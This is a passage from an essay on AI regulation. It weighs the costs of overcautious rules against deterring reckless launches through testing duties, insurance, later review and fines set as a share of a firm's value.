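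Excessive caution can also kill people. Nuclear power has proved much safer than coal and gas, yet Weil says that regulation has almost entirely stifled its development in the United States. If an AI system would cure a common disease, delaying it by a year would also harm people, though nobody could identify them. In the example with a prize of $50 billion, a regulator that refused the tested launch would cost society about $39 billion on average. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow may also protect them from competitors, and an agency with the power to stop every launch is an obvious target for regulatory capture.

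If one country requires a year of tests and another does not, developers may move to the second, or the less careful country may take the lead. Weil acknowledges that strong liability has the same problem. An agreement among the leading countries would solve it, but each government would have to trust the others not to cheat, which brings back the commitment problem.

These objections are strongest against detailed rules about how to build AI and weaker against duties to test, insure, deposit money or send an outsider an estimate of the danger. Such duties require less expertise from the state and leave the engineering to the developer. The concern about rivals applies to all of them, since even a cheap requirement takes time to meet.

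### What a later review can still do

Later sanctions can still deter a winner that gains only wealth, because a small chance of being held to account is enough to outweigh a modest prize. The AT&T and Anthropic cases show that the law can make large companies give something up. Controls applied beforehand can also fail unnoticed, so someone has to find out afterwards that a test was a sham or that an inspector took a bribe.

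Rules made in advance make that review easier, because reviewers only have to ask whether the company ran the test, bought the insurance and filed the estimate. The launch's success does not affect the answers, and the company cannot complain of retroactive punishment. Without such rules, reviewers would have to decide years later whether a lucky launch had been reckless, when almost everybody has benefited from it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts already treat a breach of safety rules as powerful evidence of negligence, so records of whether the company complied would also help anyone the launch harmed.

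Legislators can also decide in advance to set a later fine as a share of the firm's value on the day of judgment. Unlike a fixed fine, it would not become less significant as the firm grew, so the firm would gain nothing by waiting unless it expected to become too powerful to fine at all.
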